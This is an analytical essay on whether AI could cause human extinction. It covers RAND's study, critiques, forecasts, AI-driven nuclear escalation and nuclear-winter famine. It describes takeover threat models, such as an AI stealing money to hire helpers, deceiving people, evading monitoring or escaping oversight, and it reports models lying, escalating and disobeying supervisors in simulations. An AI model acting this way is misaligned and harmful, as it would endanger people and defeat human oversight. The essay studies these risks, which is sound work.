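Survival measures can reduce extinction risk from AI only if AI could plausibly kill everyone and some people could plausibly escape. Killing everyone would be much harder than killing most people. In May 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines in detail whether an AI could kill everyone.

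### Trying to prove the sceptics wrong

The RAND team were sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to refute this hypothesis. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try. They considered nuclear weapons, disease and deliberate overheating of the planet as possible means.

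They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the about 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, there would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland. They also expect people to survive the resulting nuclear winter, though estimates of its severity differ.

The team found disease harder to judge. They couldn't determine whether it was a likely route to extinction, but they couldn't rule it out, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Vermeer is a little more worried in his own article, which calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

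If a disease infected all 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99 percent of them, about 820,000 would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought that an engineered disease could probably come even closer to killing everyone it infected. The main obstacle is people who never catch it. If 1 percent of humanity isolated themselves in time, 82 million people would avoid infection, however deadly the disease was. To bring the population below 5,000, an attacker could miss only about one person in 1.6 million.

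The team expects communities to isolate themselves once they realise that a pandemic could end the species. An AI would then have to infect them or kill them in some other way. Survival measures could make this harder, since a community that runs out of food or medicine has to end its isolation.

The third tool came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and the team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this a true extinction threat but couldn't see what part AI would need to play in it. Somebody would also have to hide chemical production on a huge scale. Food stores and shelters would help little because the heat would outlast them, so the threat would have to be prevented. Vermeer recommends restricting such gases, cutting nuclear arsenals and improving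 pandemic surveillance.

An attacker could also combine methods, which would make extinction more likely, according to the RAND report. Survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to later ones, including natural disasters. Vermeer still concludes that killing everyone would be very hard, though not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident.

### Weapons that nobody has thought of

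The best-known criticism comes from the Existential Risk Observatory (2025), which objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three dangers that people already know about. In effect, RAND's researchers tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves.

The Observatory also thinks RAND exaggerated some practical obstacles. RAND expected an AI to need either human help or capable general-purpose robots to carry out a biological attack. The Observatory points out that human help might be easy to get, since an AI could steal money from a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange and hire people. The AI might also spread stories that left people unwilling to resist, and once in control it would not need to act quickly.

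One reader defended RAND, arguing that even a very intelligent AI would have a limited set of tools and that the critics should have named one that RAND missed. This is a reasonable request, but an AI that plans better than people do might think of a method that neither RAND nor its critics could name.

RAND's three scenarios leave out at least one possible route to extinction. An AI could make the planet uninhabitable through its own industrial growth, without using a weapon or aiming to kill anyone. This is the largest source of extinction in Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research. RAND's finding that extinction would have to be deliberate therefore applies to those scenarios, but not to every way AI could cause extinction.

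The hypothesis was also much easier to refute than to confirm, because one convincing scenario would have refuted it. The team's doubts about three scenarios don't rule out the ones it didn't consider, so the study is better evidence about the obstacles in those three than about the total risk.

### The four things an AI would need

RAND's team found that an AI would need four things to succeed in any of the three scenarios:

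- the aim of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it, or to deceive them and avoid detection
- a way to keep running without people to maintain it

If it lacked any of these, the team concluded, the attempt would fail. The evidence from 2026 is very different for each of them.

Nobody has shown that a current AI system aims to kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally agree today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world, but also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the AI company Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026 covers three kinds of catastrophic threat, including misalignment in high-stakes settings. In October, METR published a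 review of Anthropic's claim that this risk was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to their training or safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This is only moderately reassuring, because the argument from limited capabilities will weaken as the models improve. A person could also deliberately instruct an AI to cause extinction.

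AI is gaining control of physical systems because people are choosing to grant it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes AI entering biological research, cyber operations, military decision-making and other areas that affect nuclear stability, although it still performs unevenly. Using AI to advise an officer or analyse an experiment doesn't give it control of a weapon. But the report warns that poor oversight of powerful systems could let them escape human control and become threats themselves. It recommends independent review and detailed records wherever AI is used near nuclear weapons or in biological design.

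The strongest evidence is on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than they did.

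The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead but didn't eliminate it. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as a human, which suggests that it had been winning by supplying more information. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

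Persuading someone to donate to a children's charity is much easier than persuading them to help with a massacre. But an AI could disguise its request, perhaps as ordinary laboratory or factory work, and it would need only a few helpers out of the millions of people it could talk to. The experiments also used only text, so they don't show how well AI would persuade people by voice or over months of working together.

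Less is known about concealment. METR wasn't confident that the methods behind Anthropic's assessment would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Failing to find a hidden plan is therefore weaker evidence that no model has one, though this doesn't show that any model does.

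AI systems seem furthest from being able to survive without people. RAND's team expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died, and Cotra and Lee's debate about self-sufficient AI focused on the same problem. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) give only a rough idea of when that might change. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The survey's definition of AGI covered only non-physical work, so a system that met it might still be unable to repair a power station.

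People who work on AI safety expect much faster progress. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which 59 people answered in February 2026, found a median estimate of 2033 for AI that could do more than 90 percent of all jobs, including physical ones. That date refers to when such machines would be feasible, not when they would be built in large numbers. One respondent expected robots to be the limiting factor.

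The experts' later dates may be too cautious. In the spring 2026 survey, they expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR reported 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

An AI could also use one of the four capabilities to get another. A persuasive and patient AI could encourage people to build the robots and factories it lacked. The lack of self-sufficient machines therefore protects people well against an AI that has to act soon, but much less against one that can wait. Survival measures have a mixed effect, because keeping power-station workers alive through a pandemic would also keep the AI's data centres running, unless people identified the attacker and cut off its electricity.

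### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

Public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a disaster for humanity, are hard to use for this question. Axios notes that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control. It lists estimates including 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99 percent from the researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton called such numbers wild guesses.

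Many surveys also combine extinction with other outcomes. The 59 safety leaders gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but one of them put extinction alone below 10 percent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers reports a median of 5 percent for "extinction or similar". In Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI gave a 20 percent chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, while sceptics gave 0.12 percent. Both figures cover extinction and a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

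The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did separate catastrophe from extinction. From June to October 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The median forecasts for AI were as follows.

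| Forecasters and period | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 to 1 |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 24 to 1 |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 to 1 |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 4 to 1 |

The experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups' ratios of extinction risk to catastrophe risk were fairly close. For AI, these ratios imply a value of 0.18 to 0.25 for e, the chance in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula that a global catastrophe kills everyone. These values are rough because they come from dividing one group median by another.

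This value of e is well below 1, so survival measures might be able to reduce it. But it is high compared with its value for other dangers. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but only about a tenth as likely to cause extinction. That implies that about one in a hundred nuclear catastrophes would cause extinction.

Forecasters who gave low probabilities of extinction caused by AI mostly argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult. Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether powerful AI would arrive at all. During the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent. In the survey, they put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 percent if AGI arrived by 2070.

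There are good reasons not to rely heavily on any of these figures. The forecasting ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. The organisers also gave participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5 percent, and this may have influenced the answers. In a related survey, the public's median estimate of an extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the organisers worded the question differently. There is also no clear reason to prefer one group of forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had performed equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, but performance on those questions is little evidence of who is right about 2100.

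For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about AI catastrophe between May 19 and June 10, 2026, using the same threshold of 10 percent of humanity. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10 percent chance if it was rapid. Rapid progress meant AI that could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. In that case, experts attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI.

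The institute published no extinction figure with these results. Applying the tournament's ratios to the 10 percent forecast would give an extinction risk of 1.8 to 2.5 percent, but that assumes the ratios still hold in a world with much more capable AI. They might not, because an AI able to cause a catastrophe there would probably also be better at killing the survivors.

Some newer estimates imply a smaller gap. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, wrote in a comment on the safety leaders' survey that AI takeover within ten years was about 35 percent likely, and he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimates of what would follow. Multiplying Shlegeris's 35 percent by Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction after a takeover gives about a 9 percent chance of extinction, although the deaths might occur as late as 300 years after the takeover.

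One critic of Greenblatt expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. The critic argues that armies, hospitals and power grids limit the death toll while they work, but that little can stop an attacker once they fail. The critic gave a 29 percent chance that everyone dies or only a tiny captive population survives, and an 8 percent chance that between 1 and 99 percent of people die. If this is right, few of these disasters would leave a large free population for survival measures to help.

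### An illustrative sum

The value of survival measures depends on how much of the extinction risk from AI comes from a hostile AI, how much from a pathogen that people make with AI's help, and how much from a nuclear war that AI helps to start. None of these forecasts breaks the risk down this way, so the numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Route | Share of AI extinction risk | Cut from survival measures | Contribution to the total fall |
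|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| AI-assisted pathogen | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **14%** |

The total risk falls by 14 percent, and more than half of that reduction comes from the pathogen, which accounts for only 15 percent of the total risk.

The cut is 50 percent for both the pathogen and nuclear war, so the total reduction depends only on hostile AI's share of the risk. If that share is h, the total risk falls by 0.5 − 0.45h, which is about 7 percent when h is 95 percent, 27.5 percent when h is 50 percent, and 41 percent when h is 20 percent. Someone who accepted RAND's verdict on nuclear weapons might remove nuclear war's 5 percent share. Moving it to the pathogen would leave the total reduction at 14 percent, while moving it to hostile AI would lower the reduction to about 12 percent.

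The assumed 5 percent cut in the risk from hostile AI matters even more. It could be right if, for example, a quarter of hostile AIs depended on disease to kill the remaining survivors and survival measures defeated a fifth of those. Total risk would fall by 10 percent if survival measures did nothing against a hostile AI, and by 26 percent if they cut the risk from hostile AI by 20 percent. Perfect protection against extinction from nuclear war would raise the original 14 percent reduction only to 16.5 percent.

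A smaller percentage cut can remove more risk if the starting risk is higher. Someone who thinks AI has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction, with 95 percent of that risk from hostile AI, would expect survival measures to remove about 1.45 percentage points. Someone who puts the total at 0.4 percent, with half from hostile AI, would expect them to remove only 0.11 points. Even if survival measures were useless against hostile AI, the more worried person would expect them to remove 0.5 points, five times as much as the other person would.

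## How AI could bring about a nuclear war

Nuclear war had the smallest share of the risk in that illustration, but it is the main reason food stores matter for AI risk. Survivors would need the same food whether a border dispute or a software error started the war. AI could help start a war without controlling any weapons if the people who control them act on its mistakes or out of fear of what it will let an enemy do.

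In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke consider AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons much more dangerous than swarms of armed drones that choose their own targets. They doubt that such swarms could cause a global catastrophe in the near term, even by the chapter's low threshold of a million deaths, because armies already have cheaper means of mass destruction.

### False alarms and hurried advice

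A false alarm can start a nuclear war only if leaders believe it and fire before anyone finds the mistake. In 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites falsely reported an American attack, but the officer Stanislav Petrov decided that the satellites were wrong.

The Federation of American Scientists describes several ways AI could make a decision like Petrov's harder. Staff may be unable to see how a system reached its conclusion. People under time pressure tend to defer to a machine that seems confident, and after years of relying on one they may lose the skill to check it. Faster analysis can also lead commanders to expect faster decisions. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) adds that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots and flood them with information during a crisis.

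Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms in peacetime. Suppose it detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, about 99 percent of its alarms will be false, and an officer like Petrov should doubt them. But if the chance rises to one in 1,000 during a crisis, about 91 percent of its alarms will be real. A false alarm is therefore much easier to believe when tensions are high.

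In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, according to a CNN story recounted in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle's title is somewhat exaggerated, since stopping a ship is many decisions away from a nuclear war. But the AI's mistake led to military preparations even though people were supervising it.

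### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A state can deter a nuclear attack if it is sure to have weapons left to strike back with. Submarines and mobile missile launchers provide this assurance because they are hard to find. AI could search sonar recordings and satellite images for traces that human analysts miss. If it revealed where all the weapons were, an enemy might hope to destroy them in a single attack.

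The attacker would need to find nearly all of a state's submarines at the same time. If the state had ten at sea and the attacker had a 90 percent chance of locating each one, the chance of locating all ten would be 35 percent. If the chance of locating each one were 99 percent, the chance of locating all ten would be 90 percent. These figures assume that each search succeeds or fails independently, but a new kind of sensor might expose the whole fleet at once. Even after locating every submarine, the attacker would have to sink each one before it could launch.

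Little public evidence shows how close any navy is to this, and a navy that could do it would have good reason to keep it secret. Fear of such a breakthrough could be dangerous even if the technology didn't work. A state that expected to lose its hidden weapons might keep its missiles on higher alert or let commanders fire sooner, which would make a false alarm more likely to end in war.

### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

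The race to build advanced AI could itself lead to war. The Federation of American Scientists argues that how countries respond to a rival's progress depends largely on what their leaders expect. If they think progress will be gradual and easy to copy, they will probably compete through export controls, industrial policy and espionage. But if they think a rival is about to gain a permanent military lead, they may try to disrupt its AI infrastructure first. They could do this long before anyone had built a superintelligence, and they could be wrong about how close the rival was to gaining that lead.

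For an AI race to end in nuclear war, leaders would have to believe that falling behind was worse than risking a war, and that an attack would set the rival back by more than a few months. The rival would then have to retaliate, and the fighting would have to escalate. This argument is based on incentives, and so far no war has started this way to test it. The weakest step may be that leaders would believe an attack would work, because a country can rebuild data centres and may have copies of its models elsewhere.

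### Cyberattacks on command systems

A cyberattack could cause a nuclear war by convincing a state's leaders that they were about to lose control of their nuclear weapons. They might then use them while they still could. They might also mistake an attempt to disable their conventional forces for an attempt to disable their nuclear forces, because some command posts and sensors serve both, as the Federation of American Scientists points out.

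AI could make such attacks easier by finding software flaws faster. Biddle reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their AI systems unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. A company's network is a much easier target than a nuclear command system, which governments guard closely. But an attacker might only need to disrupt the networks around the command system at a tense moment. A third party, such as a terrorist group or a hostile AI, could also carry out the attack and leave two nuclear powers blaming each other.

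### Forged evidence

AI can also produce convincing false evidence, such as a recording of a general ordering an attack or thousands of posts about an explosion that never happened. To start a war, a forgery would have to reach someone with authority and pass whatever checks they had time to make. It would be most likely to succeed if it matched what they already feared, since people tend to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation of a threat.

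The evidence for this is indirect. AI systems out-argued elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but those conversations were about British policy, and the listeners had no intelligence agency to consult. The report about the Chinese ship was a mistake, but a forgery could follow the same path, and its maker could design it to get past the checks.

### Language models in simulated crises

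Researchers have had language models play national leaders to study how AI would behave in a nuclear crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. They could choose from 27 kinds of action, including trade talks, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The team tested five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

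GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 percent for a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. That version once explained a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." All five models tended to build up their armed forces, and the researchers found their sudden escalations hard to predict.

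These models are now very old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a longer and more demanding game. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear superpowers through crises over territory, alliances or the survival of a regime. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

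At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games. In 76 percent, a model at least threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. Some models escalated further than others.

| Share of the model's games | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic threat or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
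| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how far GPT-5.2 chose to escalate. It reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action, which the accident rule then escalated. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often when the game had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its matches. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look far more restrained. None of the three models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing badly. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred opponents, who backed down after only 25 percent of them.

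In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a different result from a similar game. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute, and found ways to avoid war at first and again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goals of a game matter more than the models' own tendencies, but they ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves instead of picking from a list, as Payne's did.

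Both experiments suggest that models are more dangerous when they have to win. That isn't very reassuring, because a government using an AI adviser in a crisis would probably tell it the government's goals.

The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked eight models for advice on 151 separate scenarios written by experts, rather than having them play a whole game. It collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. They recommended a strike in fewer than 2 percent.

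The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers put the same crisis question to a model five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, the model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once wouldn't know that a second answer might be the opposite. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 percent). Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

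The language of the prompt can change whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose enemy had no nuclear weapons. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40 percent of English trials and none of the Japanese ones. Five models recommended strikes in most trials whatever the language. In the game, a strike guaranteed victory without retaliation, so it is a poor guide to a crisis between nuclear powers. Wording also affected newer models in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, became more aggressive when primed to think in terms of coercion.

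These percentages don't estimate how likely AI is to start a war. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. No real cities are at risk in a game. The experiments also don't test whether a human leader would take the advice, which is the most important step. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models', so their results can't show whether experts would recommend nuclear threats less often. An earlier comparison that Payne cites did find models more aggressive than national-security experts in an imaginary US–China crisis. The experiments are better evidence that AI advice can change for reasons a leader wouldn't notice.

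### AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war

Armies already use AI to help choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the company Palantir, helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February. To check every target in that time, people would have had to get through an average of one every 86 seconds or less, though many officers working at once could each have spent longer.

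One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Whether AI contributed is disputed. US officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

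Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision, but said he didn't know whether Claude had played any part in the Minab strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). If a developer can't find out what its model did even months after a strike, a leader is unlikely to find out during a crisis. The war is only indirect evidence about nuclear weapons, since conventional targeting has different rules and its errors do much less harm.

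### Promises to keep humans in control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to leave any decision to launch a nuclear weapon to people: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel. Members of the US Congress also introduced a bill in 2023 to require human oversight of nuclear launches.

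*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which AI systems disobeyed their supervisors and launched nuclear strikes. Better reasoning ability didn't prevent this. A rule that only a person can launch a nuclear weapon would stop such strikes, provided the AI couldn't bypass it.

But a promise about the launch decision doesn't cover the warnings and intelligence reports that come before it. People made every decision about the Chinese ship. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI-written warning is in control under these promises, but may have little real choice. Countries also can't easily check what others have connected to their command systems. A more useful commitment might require that leaders see evidence that doesn't depend on the same AI, and have time to consider it.

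### How AI could make war less likely

The same technology could help prevent a war. An AI that compared readings from many sensors might catch errors that a tired officer would miss. If it cut false alarms by 90%, a country would expect one about every 274 years instead of every 27. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to think, unless they use the saved minutes to respond sooner. They may feel forced to do that if they expect their enemy to do the same.

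Rivera and colleagues list other arguments for AI advisers, including that they can handle more information, improve communication between officials and give less emotional advice. But less emotional advice could be a disadvantage. Payne thinks intense fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and an AI might not feel such fear.

AI could also help governments to prepare. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that it could help people understand how crises escalate, but insists that a computer must never decide to use nuclear weapons. Payne similarly suggests running thousands of simulated crises to look for weak points in deterrence, once researchers know where the models reason like people. In one of Payne's games, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack and de-escalated, but in another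 it recognised a dangerous spiral and still escalated.

AI's effect on the overall risk probably depends more on how governments use it than on the models themselves. Careful warning systems and slow procedures could make war less likely. The race for advanced AI and the hunt for submarines make it more likely, and better advice would do little about either.

### From war to extinction

To cause extinction through nuclear war, AI would have to bring about a war that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The war would have to put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to ruin harvests, the resulting famine would have to kill a large part of humanity, and the survivors would have to die out rather than recover. The probabilities of these steps multiply, as in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula.

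Published estimates cover only some of these steps, so the values in the last column are partly invented. They are based on an assumed yearly chance of full-scale war between the United States and Russia of 0.5 percent without AI and 0.75 percent with it. Over twenty years, AI would then raise the chance of war from 9.5 to 14 percent.

| Step | What estimates exist | Value used here |
|---|---|---|
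| AI causes an additional war within 20 years | 0.5 to 0.6% a year for war from the causes Denkenberger and colleagues counted; no reliable figure for AI's effect | 4.4% |
| The war produces enough soot to ruin harvests | Climate modellers disagree | 50% |
| Famine kills more than a tenth of humanity | Over 5 billion deaths from a US–Russia war on the worse estimate | 80% |
| Nobody survives or recovers | About 1 in 100 nuclear catastrophes ends in extinction, from superforecasters' medians | 1% |

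With these values, AI adds a 1.8 percent chance of a famine that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and about a 1 in 5,700 chance of extinction. The step from famine to extinction is especially uncertain. RAND's team expected people to survive a nuclear winter. If only 1 in 1,000 such famines ended in extinction, the added chance of extinction would fall to 1 in 57,000.

The third step might happen without much soot. Nick Ritchie argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* that even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and trade far from any explosion. Those failures would overwhelm governments when people most needed their help. That would make mass hunger more likely after a small nuclear war, though we can infer little from this about whether anyone would survive.

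Preparing food for such a famine would do far more to save lives than to reduce extinction risk. Halving the chance of the famine would prevent 0.9 percentage points of the added risk of catastrophe but only about 0.009 points of the added risk of extinction. The preparations would still help if AI made war less likely. If better warning systems cut the yearly chance of war from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, the chance of a war within twenty years would be 7.7 percent.

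## Feeding people when sunlight or industry fails

A nuclear war could starve people thousands of kilometres from any explosion, because smoke from burning cities can dim the sun over the whole planet. Researchers use the term "abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios" for this nuclear winter and for the cold years after a huge eruption or asteroid impact. Nuclear war is by far the most likely cause. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, cite rough yearly chances of 1 percent for a nuclear war, 0.01 percent for a supervolcano and 0.0001 percent for a large asteroid or comet.

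### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat of a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more in the rubble. Where there is enough to burn, these fires can merge into a firestorm, a single enormous fire whose column of hot air carries smoke far upwards. The height the smoke reaches strongly affects how long it stays in the air. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, explains that rain and settling clear particles from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Particles in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. Sunlight heats the black soot there, which makes it rise further, and winds spread it around the world.

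Less sunlight then reaches the ground. In the simulations, land starts to cool within weeks and is coldest two or three years after the war. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls. Damage to the ozone layer lets in more ultraviolet light. Crops grow slowly, and frost kills many of them before harvest. The oceans cool less than the land but take longer to recover.

Researchers measure the severity of a nuclear winter in teragrams (Tg) of soot in the stratosphere, each equal to a million tonnes. The usual worst case is 150 Tg, which would require 4,400 weapons, each nearly seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, to explode over cities. According to Rivers and colleagues, by the end of the second year the world's croplands would be 16°C colder on average and get 85 percent less sunlight and 68 percent less rain.

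Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, simulated six major crops, assuming farmers changed nothing. In the worst year, global crop calories fell by 23 percent with 16 Tg of soot, 53 percent with 47 Tg and 85 percent with 150 Tg. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, report that even 5 Tg, from a limited war between India and Pakistan, could cut production of the four main crops by about 12 percent in the first year. That is much more than the worst natural variation on record.

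Robock and colleagues think famine could threaten one to two billion people after a smaller nuclear war and kill about six billion after a war that produces 150 Tg of soot. The second figure assumes that food trade stops and people adapt only modestly, for example by eating half of their livestock and half of the crops normally fed to animals. It could be too low because it leaves out radioactive fallout and the loss of fertiliser, transport and public order.

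### How much soot would rise

All of these figures start from soot that is already in the stratosphere. Whether it would get there is the main scientific dispute.

Two groups have simulated a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and they disagree about whether it would cool the planet much. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to how much soot the fires would produce and what kind of fire an explosion would start in a crowded city. A group from American universities and the National Center for Atmospheric Research expects severe global cooling. A group at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, thinks concrete cities would burn too weakly to cause firestorms. In the Los Alamos group's main simulation, the fires produced about 3 Tg of soot, but only about 0.2 Tg reached the stratosphere.

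The university scientists object that Los Alamos modelled an area more like a suburb than a dense city and followed the fire for only 40 minutes. The simulation also left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses in rising smoke, which lifts the smoke higher. Later work on moist plumes suggests this omission was serious. But that work shows what happens once a firestorm forms, and it's still unclear how easily a modern city would produce one. Jehn (2026) reports in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* that estimates of how well cities burn range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

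Scientists' views on how severe a nuclear winter would be tend to match their employers' interests. The historian Andrew Ross points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) that the sceptics mostly work at laboratories that design nuclear weapons. A severe nuclear winter would make even a successful first strike suicidal, which is a problem for any strategy that depends on being able to launch one. Scientists' motives aren't evidence of how a city would burn, though. Jehn complains, more practically, that outsiders can't easily get the Los Alamos data and code to check them. But Jehn also concedes that the alarming results come from a small number of researchers who often reuse the same simulations, and that critics find their assumptions too pessimistic.

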